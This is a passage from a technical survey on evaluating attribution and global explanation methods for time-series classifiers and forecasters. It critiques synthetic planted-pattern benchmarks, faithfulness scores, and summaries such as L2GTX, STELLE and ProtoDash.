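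They also altered the highlighted readings, as in the tests described earlier, but drew the replacement values from the process that had generated the background. They could do this only because they knew the process. This avoids implausible individual values, but the training data still contained no half-erased boxes.

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did, and many combinations of the two did little better than a random ranking. The methods usually found the right time steps but tended to highlight nearly every variable within them. If 5 of the 50 variables carry the signal at some step and the heatmap highlights all 50, recall at that step is 1 but precision is 0.1. The heatmaps were much better when a convolutional network treated the whole array as an image, or when the researchers joined all the variables into one long series.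 Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods confuse the time axis with the variable axis, but they could not explain mathematically why.

Temporal saliency rescaling scores time steps and variables separately. It first masks all the variables at one step, recomputes the whole heatmap, and adds up the absolute changes to get a score for that step. For each step whose score exceeds a threshold, it then masks one variable at a time and scores each variable in the same way. The final attribution is the product of the two scores. On a temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 with a fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving one.

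These gains are modest for the extra computation. If 20 of the 50 steps pass the threshold, the method needs 50 + 20 × 50 = 1,050 extra heatmaps for each series. It can also fail completely, because it measures changes in the heatmap instead of the output. For example, a linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so masking a reading never changes the heatmap, and rescaled gradients would be zero everywhere.

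Ismail and colleagues also noticed that the methods with the steepest losses of accuracy after masking had, in most cases, the lowest precision and recall, so a steep loss did not mean that a method had found the planted readings.

### When planted patterns and alterations disagree

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions* (June 2025) studied this disagreement in much simpler data. Baer and colleagues generated single-variable series of 150 steps, each made of random noise plus one pattern at a random position. The pattern was a level shift, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising ramp. Both classes contained the same shape and differed only in its height or length. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0 and lasted 60 steps in both. In the other four, it lasted 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0, with the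 same height.

For each dataset, they trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 series and explained the predictions for 300 others with plain gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion. Every network had at least 90 per cent accuracy except one InceptionTime, which reached 72 per cent on pulses of different heights. They scored each heatmap with AUC-PR′ and the degradation score. For the degradation score, they replaced as many time steps as the pattern contained with zeros or random noise.

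AUC-PR′ was higher for class 1, the class with the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Within each class of each dataset, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, where 1 means identical rankings of the heatmaps. The degradation score alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which heatmaps highlighted the pattern.

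The reversal between classes came mainly from one of the two networks. The next table shows feature occlusion on sine waves of different heights, replacing occluded values with zero.

| Network | AUC-PR′, class 0 | AUC-PR′, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| InceptionTime | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

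On ResNet, the two tests favour opposite classes. On InceptionTime, the degradation score hardly distinguishes between the classes overall. When the detailed InceptionTime results are averaged over methods and replacements, the degradation score favours class 1 in five of the eight datasets, and AUC-PR′ also favours class 1 in those five. So the two kinds of test need not contradict each other on such data, and something about how ResNet solved the task probably contributed to the disagreement there.

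The comparison between classes is also uneven in the datasets with different lengths, because the test altered 60 steps in class 1 and only 30 in class 0. Baer and colleagues conclude that alteration tests measure how sensitive the model is to certain steps, which may not show whether a heatmap has located the distinguishing pattern. They recommend caution with alteration tests, but their results give equal reason to doubt treating the planted pattern as the correct answer.

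### What separates the classes and what the model uses

A planted pattern shows where the data differ between classes. A model does not need to use the whole pattern, and an attribution is supposed to show what the model used.

When the level shifts differed in length, both networks classified every test series correctly, but the average AUC-PR′ for class 1 was about 0.01, no better than chance. Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions concentrated on the points where the level changes. A network that measures the distance between the two edges doesn't need the readings in the middle. Suppose the shift covers steps 46 to 105 and the network uses two readings on either side of each edge. A correct heatmap would highlight steps 44 to 47 and 104 to 107. Only four of these eight steps are inside the pattern, so the correct heatmap would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 4/60, or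 about 0.07.

The steps just after a short pattern are also real evidence in these datasets. A network recognises class 0 partly because the pattern stops after 30 steps, so the absence of a signal at the next step matters, even though that step is labelled as background in the answer key.

In the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, a network could ignore nearly all of the pattern and still reach the required 95 per cent accuracy. With independent random noise and a large fixed box, at least 875 readings carry the signal. A model that adds up any three of them and checks the sign of the total would be right 95.8 per cent of the time. A heatmap highlighting only those three readings would have perfect precision but a recall of about 0.3 per cent. Trained networks probably use many more than three, but their accuracy is not enough to determine how many. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that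 a model may not need all the informative readings, but still measure recall against all of them.

Experiments on images confirm that this happens. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a network reached 100 per cent training accuracy on pictures that each had planted objects at the centre and the edge, but it had learned to use only the objects at the edge.

A model can also use something outside the pattern. Baer warns that the classes in generated data may differ in unintended ways, such as in their overall statistics, and that a network can learn these differences as a shortcut. The June 2025 datasets may have this flaw. The description suggests that the researchers rescaled each series to a standard deviation of 1. This would shrink a series with a tall sine wave, including its background noise, more than one with a low wave. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 0.75 in class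 1 and 0.91 in class 0. A network could learn a good deal about the class from the 90 steps outside the wave, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would get a lower score.

### Planted drivers in forecasting

Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to forecasting in 2026, and their results show how hard it is to tell whether an explanation is bad or the model uses the wrong evidence. They generated 96-step histories of four variables, each with its own level, scale and daily cycle. In about half the cases, they planted a driver, an event in the history that changes the next 24 values of the same variable. The histories also contained slow waves that have no effect on the future and that a good explanation should ignore.

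The driver was a six-step pulse, the same pulse with a decoy (a weaker, noisier copy elsewhere in the history), or a 24-step ramp. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen step of the driver ranks above a randomly chosen step outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The first row is the explanation that the forecaster by Zheng and colleagues produces as part of its forecast. PatchDecomp, another readable forecaster, also explains its own forecasts. The remaining methods explain the forecaster by Zheng and colleagues.

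| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into their forecaster | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 |
| TIMING | 0.524 | 0.530 | 0.424 |

Zheng and colleagues say that PatchDecomp does worse with the decoy because its forecaster uses the decoy. If so, its explanation correctly highlights the decoy, and the lower score reflects what the model has learned. Their own forecaster also selected the decoy when they weakened the penalty on the amount of input it reads, and its score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. An explanation that accurately reported this choice would have scored much lower than a random one. The decoy also contains some information about the future, so a forecaster may have good reason to read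 both copies of a noisy pulse.

The ramp has the same problem as the level shifts. The future depends on how far the ramp rises, which a model could estimate from a few readings near its two ends, but the answer key includes all 24 steps. Zheng and colleagues say this is why every method had low recall.

The benchmark also suits their forecaster, because they generated the data from the same components it is built to separate. Even so, the forecaster did not have the highest precision. On plain pulses, its average precision was 0.47, against 0.71 for occlusion and 0.76 for PatchDecomp, because it tended to select extra time steps around each event.

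### Taking the answer from the model

Researchers can plant patterns that they can remove cleanly, then measure how the trained model responds. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label from those that influence the model, and use the features that influence the model as the ground truth.

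They started from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, where the combination of parts determines the class. To turn a bird into a time series, they traced its outline and recorded the distance from each point to a fixed centre, which gave up to 1,251 steps. To measure the importance of the wings, they removed them from the picture, traced the new outline, and computed

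*g*(wings) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without wings)

This value is the true importance of every step in the wing section of the outline. The original FunnyBirds framework also trains models on birds with missing parts, so that such inputs resemble the training data.

The classifier used a large set of random filters followed by a linear model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the classes, was only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this weakness does not matter, because the answer key describes the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. They compared the answer key with the output of several attribution methods, including RISE, which masks many random parts of the input and averages the results, and T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for windows of the series. One measure, similarity, is the overlap between the true and estimated importance when each sums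 to 1, so identical distributions score 1. The other is the chance that an important step outranks a random one.

| Method | Similarity | Ranking (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, selected regions | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

No method came close to the true distribution. KernelSHAP scored almost zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to KernelSHAP treating each of the 1,251 steps as independent, and possibly to the small reference set they gave it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how KernelSHAP performs with longer segments.

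This answer key is closer to what an attribution should describe, but it is also an attribution, with its own definition of removal. It removes one part at a time, so if a beak and a tail are each enough to identify a bird, both get a true importance of zero. The Shapley formula would divide the credit between them. Removing a part also changes the length of the outline, which can shift later parts to different steps.

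The same paper's experiment on tabular data shows how much the definition of true importance affects the scores. It defines a variable's true importance as the change in output when the variable falls by one-hundredth of its range. The gradient method scored 0.98 for similarity, while integrated gradients scored 0.64 and KernelSHAP 0.60, because this definition is almost that of a gradient. RISE may have a smaller advantage of the same kind on time series, because it also removes stretches of the series and records the change in output.

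### Models with a known computation

If researchers write the model themselves, they know which inputs it uses. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) did this for recurrent networks that read sequences of symbols, setting the weights of four networks by hand. One network counts symbols, for example, and another moves between a fixed set of states. All five attribution methods tested produced wrong heatmaps, even though the networks followed simple rules. This is stronger evidence against the methods than a low score on a trained network, because a trained network might have learned something other than the intended rule.

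*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) builds an image classifier by hand for the same reason, and argues that designing training data to force a network to use the right features would be harder, and perhaps impossible. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses an even simpler model, which outputs the share of the marked pixels present in the picture. This model follows the answer key perfectly, but it has no network layers, so it cannot be used to test methods that read them.

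However, handmade models may not resemble trained ones. *AttributionLab* warns that evaluations based only on designed networks could be biased. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises a similar objection to taking reference answers from readable models such as linear ones, because researchers developed attribution methods for opaque models. Tunyi's simulated linear systems have this limitation too.

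Even with a known formula, such as the toy model *f*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂, the correct scores can depend on the baseline. Additive functions avoid much of this difficulty because each input makes a separate contribution. If *f*(*x*) = *x*₁² + 3*x*₂ and both inputs equal 2, then against a baseline of zero the first contributes 4 and the second 6. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) generates climate-like data from such functions and trains a network to imitate them. This tests the size and sign of each score as well as its location. But the known contributions are correct for the network only to the extent that it has learned the function in the same additive form.

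A more limited test doesn't require knowing the full correct attribution. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) sets up image models so that some parts of the input cannot affect the output, which makes any attribution to those parts an error. For forecasting, one could connect a network to only the last 48 hours of a 168-hour record and check whether a method highlights the first 120 hours. Highlighting them would be a serious fault, but avoiding them would show only that the method ignores disconnected inputs.

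Researchers can also design the data more carefully. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) examined an earlier image benchmark that assumed the correct attribution was either the foreground or the background. That assumption was invalid, because a single model trained on the benchmark could reach high accuracy given the foreground alone, the background alone or both. The paper's remedy is to change the data so that a model must use the target feature to be accurate. A similar check for time series would be to erase the planted pattern, train a new classifier on what remains and confirm that it does no better than chance. This would reveal shortcuts such as the rescaled background, but it could not show that a network uses the whole pattern.

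### From artificial series to real ones

Most planted series contain one short pattern in simple noise, while a real heart trace has several related waves, slow drift and differences between patients. In their June 2025 experiments, Baer and colleagues tested two networks and three general attribution methods on single-variable series, and they do not claim that the results extend to more complicated patterns. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think artificial benchmarks should supplement tests on real data rather than replace them.

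More realistic backgrounds would improve these tests. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image explanations, places simple shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and lets only the shape determine the class. One could do the same with real heart traces from healthy people, which have realistic drift and autocorrelation, by adding a small bump to half of them and training a network to detect it. But a method that explains this network well might still fail on one that diagnoses heart attacks.

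Some studies therefore combine both kinds of evidence. *TimeSliver* (2026) scores attributions against planted steps in artificial data. For real data, it retrains four network designs on only the highest-ranked steps. Like the retraining tests mentioned earlier, this gives only weak evidence of which steps the original model used.

Failure on a planted pattern counts against a method only if independent evidence shows that the model uses the pattern. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the task may have been unusually easy. A low score can also reflect unsuitable settings. TIMING had the highest cumulative prediction difference on six real datasets, yet it scored close to chance in the forecasting benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran it there with its default settings, which hold 50 stretches of at least 10 steps fixed at a time. Those settings suited intensive-care records,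 but the stretches cover almost all of a 96-step history, which leaves the method few readings to vary.

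## Global explanations built from attributions, events and rules

An attribution describes one output, but a hospital that uses an ECG classifier also needs to know what the classifier responds to across all its patients. One way to find out is to combine the attributions for many ECGs, though the result can misdescribe the model even when every attribution is correct.

### Averaging attributions

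Suppose a model reads six values and outputs 1 if one of them is a pulse of height 1, at any step, and 0 if all six are zero. For a series with a pulse at step 4, a good attribution gives step 4 a score of 1 and the other steps 0. If pulses are equally common at every step, the average score over all the pulse series is 1/6 at each step. Each local explanation is correct, but the average doesn't show the rule "a pulse anywhere". A model that returned the mean of the six values would give the same average scores on series in which every value is 1.

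Signed scores can also cancel when averaged, as they did for *f*₂ in the two-step series. Averaging absolute values prevents this, but then a step that scores +0.5 in half the series and −0.5 in the other half gets the same average as one that scores +0.5 in every series. Taking absolute values doesn't change the averages for the pulse detector, which has no negative scores. Plotting the distribution of its scores at each step would show a 1 in one-sixth of the series and a 0 in the rest, but not that exactly one step scores 1 in each series.

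Averaging attributions works better when a position means the same thing in every series. In forecasting, we can count steps backwards from the forecast, so an average over 1,000 districts could correctly show that the reading 24 hours earlier matters most. In a light spectrum, each position is a fixed wavelength. In heart traces that start at arbitrary moments, the same position can fall on different parts of the heartbeat.

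Methods that use a network's internal features have the same difficulty. Mekonnen's *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* describes a method that averages class activation maps (heatmaps from the network's last convolutional layer) over all the training series of a class. Another method, TSViz, groups the network's filters (its internal pattern detectors) by how similarly they respond. Its explanations aren't tied to fixed positions, but someone still has to work out what each group detects.

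*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati et al., 2023) explains forecasts through features that the user defines in advance, such as last week's average or the reading one day earlier. It trains a tree-based surrogate to predict the forecaster's output from these features, then computes SHAP values for the surrogate. Combining the values over many forecasts gives a global explanation in terms familiar to the user. The values describe the surrogate, so they apply to the forecaster only as far as the two models agree. The surrogate will probably match the forecaster less closely over a whole dataset than near a single forecast, because it has to imitate the forecaster in many more situations.

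### Events instead of positions

An explanation can also describe what the series does, such as rising or reaching a peak. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio introduced a local method of this kind, later named LOMATCE, in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*. It recognises four types of event. Rises and falls each have a start time, a duration and an average slope, while peaks and troughs each have a time and a value.

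Like LIME, LOMATCE makes altered copies of the series and weights them by their similarity to the original. It replaces random segments with zeros or averages, and measures similarity with a distance that allows for stretching in time. It then extracts the events from all the copies, groups similar events of each type into clusters, and counts the events from each cluster in each copy. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate that predicts the model's output from these counts. If copies with an early peak typically get a probability 0.3 higher than otherwise similar copies without one, the "early peak" cluster scores about 0.3.

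The alterations can also create events. Overwriting a stretch with zeros often adds a sudden fall at one end and a sudden rise at the other, and the surrogate counts these too. This may be one reason the fit depends on the replacement. Mekonnen and colleagues explained 100 test series from each of two datasets and measured how well the surrogate reproduced the model's outputs. On ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, the average fidelity was 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with means. On GunPoint, the recordings of actors drawing a gun or pointing, it was 0.64 with zeros and 0.44 with means. Mekonnen and colleagues suggest that zeros may preserve the model's local behaviour better. But each score is measured on its own set of altered copies, so the copies with zeros may have been easier to imitate.

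### From events to a summary of each class

*L2GTX* combines LOMATCE explanations into a summary for each class. It samples 15 series per class, or 30 for the larger datasets, explains each one and keeps only the highest-scoring clusters. Because LOMATCE forms clusters separately for each series, "peak cluster 2" in one series may be unrelated to "peak cluster 2" in another. L2GTX therefore merges clusters of the same event type whose centres are close together. A setting *p* controls how much merging it does. At *p* = 95, it makes about 95 per cent of the possible merges, which leaves only a few broad clusters.

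It then builds a matrix *M* with a row for each series and a column for each merged cluster. The entry *M*ᵢⱼ is the total importance that series *i* gave to the events in cluster *j*. The global importance of a cluster is

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*M*ᵢⱼ|)

Here is a small example with three series and three clusters.

| | Early rise | Late peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Series B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
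| Series C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Global importance | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The user sets a budget, the maximum number of series the summary can use. L2GTX picks them one at a time, taking the series that adds the most global importance from clusters not yet covered. With a budget of two, it first picks A, which covers 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.50, and then C, which adds 0.45, whereas B would add nothing. This selection rule comes from SP-LIME, a version of LIME that presents the chosen examples themselves as the global explanation. L2GTX instead pools the events from the chosen series and reports the mean and standard deviation of their times, durations and values.

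For the pulse detector, a single merged cluster would give "a peak of height 1 at step 3.5 ± 1.7". This is much better than 1/6 at every step, because it includes the shape and height. But the reader cannot tell whether the model accepts a pulse anywhere or prefers one near the middle.

Signed scores can still cancel when L2GTX merges clusters. For example, if an early rise in a trace scores +0.5 and a later one scores −0.5, merging their clusters gives a matrix entry of zero. Global importance uses absolute values, but the selection step counts a cluster as covered only if its entry is positive. Evidence against a class can therefore rank as important without affecting which series the method picks.

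The published examples come from two datasets in which positions are comparable. In Coffee, which contains spectra of two kinds of bean, both networks tested gave importance to steps 210 to 240. The summary for Robusta consisted mainly of high peaks, while the one for Arabica combined lower peaks with troughs, which matches what spectroscopists report. In ECG200, where each series is one heartbeat, the summary for normal beats had many events of moderate importance, and the summary for heart attacks had fewer, more pronounced ones. These results are plausible, but they do not show that the networks rely on those events. An average start time would mean much less for continuous engine noise, as in FordA, than for a single heartbeat.

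### What the faithfulness score measures

*L2GTX* measures global faithfulness as the average *R*² of the local surrogates over the chosen series. For each series, *R*² is the share of variation in the model's output across altered copies of the series that the surrogate explains. The table shows the results at *p* = 95 for a convolutional network (FCN) and a version with an added recurrent branch (LSTM-FCN). CBF is an artificial dataset with three shapes.

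| Dataset | FCN | LSTM-FCN |
|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.792 | 0.831 |
| GunPoint | 0.597 | 0.638 |
| Coffee | 0.678 | 0.608 |
| FordA | 0.672 | 0.627 |
| FordB | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| CBF | 0.625 | 0.502 |

These twelve scores do not test the class summaries. LOMATCE fits its surrogates before L2GTX merges any clusters, and the score calculation never uses the summaries.

This also undermines the paper's main result. L2GTX compared four values of *p* from 25 to 95, and faithfulness changed by less than 0.02 in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and network. The paper concludes that merging clusters does not reduce faithfulness. But *p* can affect the score only by changing which series the method chooses. The budget was also equal to the number of series sampled per class, so if the selection ran separately for each class, it chose all of them and *p* had no effect. The scores would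 have been just as stable if merging had destroyed all the useful information.

The scores do measure the quality of the local surrogates that L2GTX summarises. On CBF with the LSTM-FCN, these surrogates left half of the variation unexplained.

An earlier global method that Mekonnen describes is easier to test. It counts the events in each series and trains a decision tree to predict the classifier's output from the counts. For example, a branch might predict "heart attack" for a series with two or more early rises and no late trough. Anyone can apply the tree to a new series and compare its answer with the classifier's. The L2GTX paper correctly objects that the tree gives no control over how well it explains individual series, but the tree's overall agreement with the classifier can still be measured.

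### Attention summarised by class

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, summarise each class using a transformer's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network uses one position in a series when processing another. They first convert each reading to one of three or five symbols, such as "low", "middle" and "high", and train the network on these symbols. They then combine the attention weights from all parts of the network into one matrix per series.

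Their global coherence representation (GCR) adds up these matrices for each class, keeping a separate total for every pair of symbols at every pair of positions. For 100 steps and five symbols, that is 5 × 5 × 100 × 100 = 250,000 numbers per class. A simplified version has one number for each symbol at each position, or 500 per class. It can show, for example, that high values early and low values late are typical of a falling trend.

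The GCR can also classify series. In the simplified version, if *P*ᵢ(*v*, *c*) is the number for symbol *v* at position *i* in class *c*, the score of a series is

*S*(*c*) = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *c*) / Σᵢ maxᵥ *P*ᵢ(*v*, *c*)

and the class with the highest score wins. Suppose the numbers for "high" at three steps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the falling class and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the rising class, with the numbers for "low" reversed. The series high, high, low then scores (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9)/2.3 = 1 for falling and (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/2.3 = 0.30 for rising.

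This classifier fails on the pulse detector. Suppose the network's attention is entirely on the pulse when there is one, and spread evenly over all six steps when there isn't. In the pulse class, "high" then has the largest number at every position, but a pulse series is high at only one position, so it scores 1/6 for that class. It scores 5/6 for the other class, because five of its readings are low. The GCR would therefore assign every pulse series to the wrong class, even though the attention was entirely on the pulse.

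Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that attention tends to highlight notable values whatever the class, so one of their variants lowers a symbol's score for one class if the symbol also attracts attention in the others. They test the summary by measuring its fidelity, defined as the share of series for which the summary and the network choose the same class.

However, they summarise the network trained on symbols. In 170 runs on 37 datasets, the networks trained on symbols were 63 per cent accurate and those trained on the original readings were 64 per cent accurate, but the two agreed on only 66 per cent of the test series. Where the network trained on symbols was more than 75 per cent accurate, agreement rose to 79 per cent with five symbols and 72 per cent with three. Some of this disagreement would probably have occurred anyway, since two networks trained on identical data can also differ.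 Even so, a faithful summary of the network trained on symbols could be wrong about a network that a hospital already uses.

### Maps of many attributions

A scatter plot can show a whole dataset of attributions without averaging them. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) computes an attribution for every series and plots each one as a point, so that series with similar attributions lie close together. A user can select a point, edit the series behind it and see where the edited version appears on the plot.

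On FordA, the raw series overlapped heavily in these plots, while the attributions formed clear groups by predicted class. The researchers interpret these groups as showing how the model represents the data. But some of the separation follows from how attributions are calculated. Attributions that satisfy completeness sum to the model's output minus a constant, so they already contain the prediction. The software also offers over a hundred combinations of data, attribution method and projection, and hides those that separate the groups poorly, judging separation more by predicted class than by true class. Clear groups are therefore weak evidence that the model uses distinct strategies.

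Editing individual series is more informative. Two signal-processing engineers who advised on the system examined a series near the border between the groups. Changing single high-scoring readings did not flip the prediction, but lowering a smooth region around one of them did, and the engineers suspected that low values led to the "normal" class. In a separate example, Schlegel and colleagues flipped a misclassification by editing a few readings, then tried the same edits with a more accurate network, whose prediction did not change. Turning the engineers' suspicion into a global explanation would require lowering the same kind of region in many series and counting how often the prediction flipped. The reported use cases and engineers' feedback show that the plots can help users form hypotheses, but not how often those hypotheses are right.

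### Rules about time

The rule that averaging lost is easy to write in signal temporal logic, a formal language that engineers use to state requirements for signals. Its operator **F** means "at some point in this interval" and **G** means "throughout this interval". The pulse rule is

**F**[1,6] (*x* ≥ 0.5)

The formula also has a numerical value, called robustness, which measures how far a series is from the boundary between satisfying and violating it. For **F**, robustness is the largest value of *x* − 0.5 in the interval. It is 0.5 for a series with a pulse at any of the six steps and −0.5 for a series of zeros. For **G**, it would be the smallest value of *x* − 0.5, so a series with a single pulse would not satisfy the formula.

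In *Guided by Stars*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) build such formulas into a classifier called STELLE. They generate formulas at random and keep a varied set. For each new series, STELLE calculates how closely the series matches each formula, and gives more weight to formulas on which the series differs strongly from the other classes. A small neural network then turns the weighted values into a prediction. This network is not readable, so STELLE uses integrated gradients to identify which formulas mattered. Its explanations are therefore only partly built into the model, and they need testing like any others.

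The readable design also lowered accuracy. Across ten datasets, STELLE averaged 64 per cent, while several opaque classifiers averaged between 76 and 79 per cent.

In STELLE, a local explanation joins the most important formulas with "and". For a global explanation, STELLE collects the formulas for all the training series of a class, looks for the smallest and simplest set that separates those series from the rest, and joins them with "or". For one class of hand gestures in the ERing dataset, the global formula has three alternatives. The first is that the second sensor exceeds 1.84 at some point between steps 12 and 19. The second is redundant because it adds another condition to the first, so any series that meets it already meets the first.

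The table compares the whole classifier's accuracy with the performance of the class formulas alone. Recall is the share of a class's series that its formula accepts, and precision is the share of accepted series that belong to the class.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Formula recall | Formula precision | Symbols per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 96% | 50.0% | 87.0% | 30 |
| ERing | 84% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 9 |
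| Epilepsy | 94% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 102 |

The formulas miss between a quarter and a half of the series in their classes, so the classifier must be using information that they leave out. The Epilepsy formulas are also far too long to take in at a glance. (The paper's headline measure, separability, is harder to interpret. It is 60.6 per cent for BasicMotions, but by the paper's own definition, a recall of 50 per cent and a specificity of 97.5 per cent should give about 86 per cent if the four classes are equally common.)

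A more basic problem is that STELLE selects its global formulas using the true labels of the training series instead of the classifier's predictions. Ferfoglia and colleagues do this so that the formulas reflect the classes and not the model's biases, but a user of the model needs to know about those biases. If an ECG classifier responded to signal drift caused by loose electrodes, a formula chosen to fit the true diagnoses could leave the drift out.

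### Predicting the model from its summary

A direct test of a global explanation is to predict the model's outputs from the explanation alone, on series that were not used to build it, and compare the predictions with the actual outputs. For a classifier, the result is the share of predicted classes that match the model's, as in the fidelity measure that Schwenke and Atzmueller use. For a forecaster, it could be the *R*² between the predicted forecasts and the model's forecasts.

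Average attributions cannot be tested this way on their own because they do not define how to compute an output from a series. If we used the six averages of 1/6 as weights, one pulse of height 1 would get the same total as six readings of 1/6 each, but the model detects only the pulse. The temporal-logic formula for the pulse can be tested as it is and would match the model every time. An L2GTX summary would first need a decision rule. For example, we could find which of each class's events occur in the new series within one standard deviation of their usual time, add up their importance scores, and choose the class with the highest total. A poor result could then be due to either the summary or the added rule.

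The share of matches needs a baseline. If a model labels 90 of 100 unseen traces "normal", the summary "always normal" matches it 90 times, so the results should be reported separately for each class. A classifier trained without access to the model can also match it fairly often, because both have learned the same task. In experiments by Schwenke and Atzmueller, a shapelet-based classifier trained only on the labels agreed with the original transformer on 62 per cent of test series. A summary that matched no more often would add no information specific to the transformer.

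The model's mistakes best show whether an explanation describes the model or only the true classes. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90 of 100 unseen series. A perfect description of the true classes would match the model on those 90 and on none of the 10 errors. A good description of the model would also predict some of the errors, for example that the model will diagnose heart attacks in healthy patients with loose electrodes. Testing whether the STELLE formulas predict errors would require a large test set, because an accurate model makes few mistakes. The Epilepsy dataset has 138 test series, so a model with 94 per cent accuracy would make only about 8 errors.

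Some summaries do not make a prediction for every series. Their results should include both coverage, the share of series they apply to, and precision, the share of those they get right. Having a program apply the summary also helps, because the result then does not depend on how well a person has understood it.

A summary may predict a model's outputs well but still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Suppose a summary is based on the 18:00 reading, but the forecaster uses the 17:00 reading. Their predictions will agree on most days because demand changes little in an hour. Changing the 17:00 reading alone would expose the mistake, but it could also create an off-distribution input.

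## Global explanations made of examples, and what people infer from them

A global explanation can also consist of a few series shown with the model's outputs, from which the reader works out the general rule. This approach works with any model, but several rules usually fit the same examples. Suppose a reader sees that the pulse detector outputs 1 for a series with a pulse at step 2 and for another with a pulse at step 5, but 0 for a series of six zeros. The reader might conclude that the model detects a pulse at any step, or that it outputs 1 whenever the mean is above zero. A fourth series with six readings of 0.2 would distinguish between these rules, because its mean is above zero but no reading reaches the 0.5 that the detector's rule requires. The examples the method selects therefore strongly affect what a reader can learn.

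### Typical examples, exceptions and coverage

The simplest approach is to choose typical examples, or prototypes. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, look for a small set of weighted examples that together resemble the whole dataset. They minimise a quantity based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions:

(1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*n*) Σ *w*ⱼ *k*(*z*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ) + Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

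Here *k* is the similarity of two series, *x* denotes the *n* series in the data, *z* the prototypes and *w* their non-negative weights. The first term does not depend on the prototypes. The second favours prototypes that resemble many series, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

Suppose the data consist of nine identical working days of electricity demand and one holiday, with a similarity of 1 between identical days and 0 otherwise. The best single prototype is a working day with a weight of 0.9, which reduces the discrepancy to 0.01. ProtoDash then scores each series by its average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen. A second working day scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the holiday scores 0.1, so ProtoDash adds the holiday with a weight of 0.1. The weights show the reader how common each kind of day is.

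A short list of prototypes may leave out rare cases. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that readers also need "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, first picks unweighted prototypes. It then picks criticisms using a function that is large where the data and the prototypes differ most. *MMDCritic*, DEEL's documentation of a software version, calls this the witness function. If the prototype is a working day, a holiday would be a natural criticism.

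ProtoDash and MMD-critic summarise the data. They use the model only to get an output for each chosen example, so they could choose the same examples for two very different models trained on the same data. LIME's submodular pick, the selection rule L2GTX uses for its class summaries, does depend on the model, because it picks examples whose LIME explanations together cover the most important features. Finding the best set is too slow in general, but repeatedly adding the example that increases coverage most guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

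Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on people who had to choose between two text classifiers. The first scored 94.0 per cent on its test data but only 57.3 per cent on newly collected websites, because it relied on names and email headers. The second, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6 per cent on its test data and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Each participant saw six documents with explanations, and 100 people took part in each version of the experiment. Those who saw documents chosen by submodular pick identified the better classifier much more often than those who saw randomly chosen ones.

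The rule requires features that mean the same thing in every input, as words do. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for future work because a patch in one photograph does not correspond to a patch in another. Time steps also do not correspond from one series to another.

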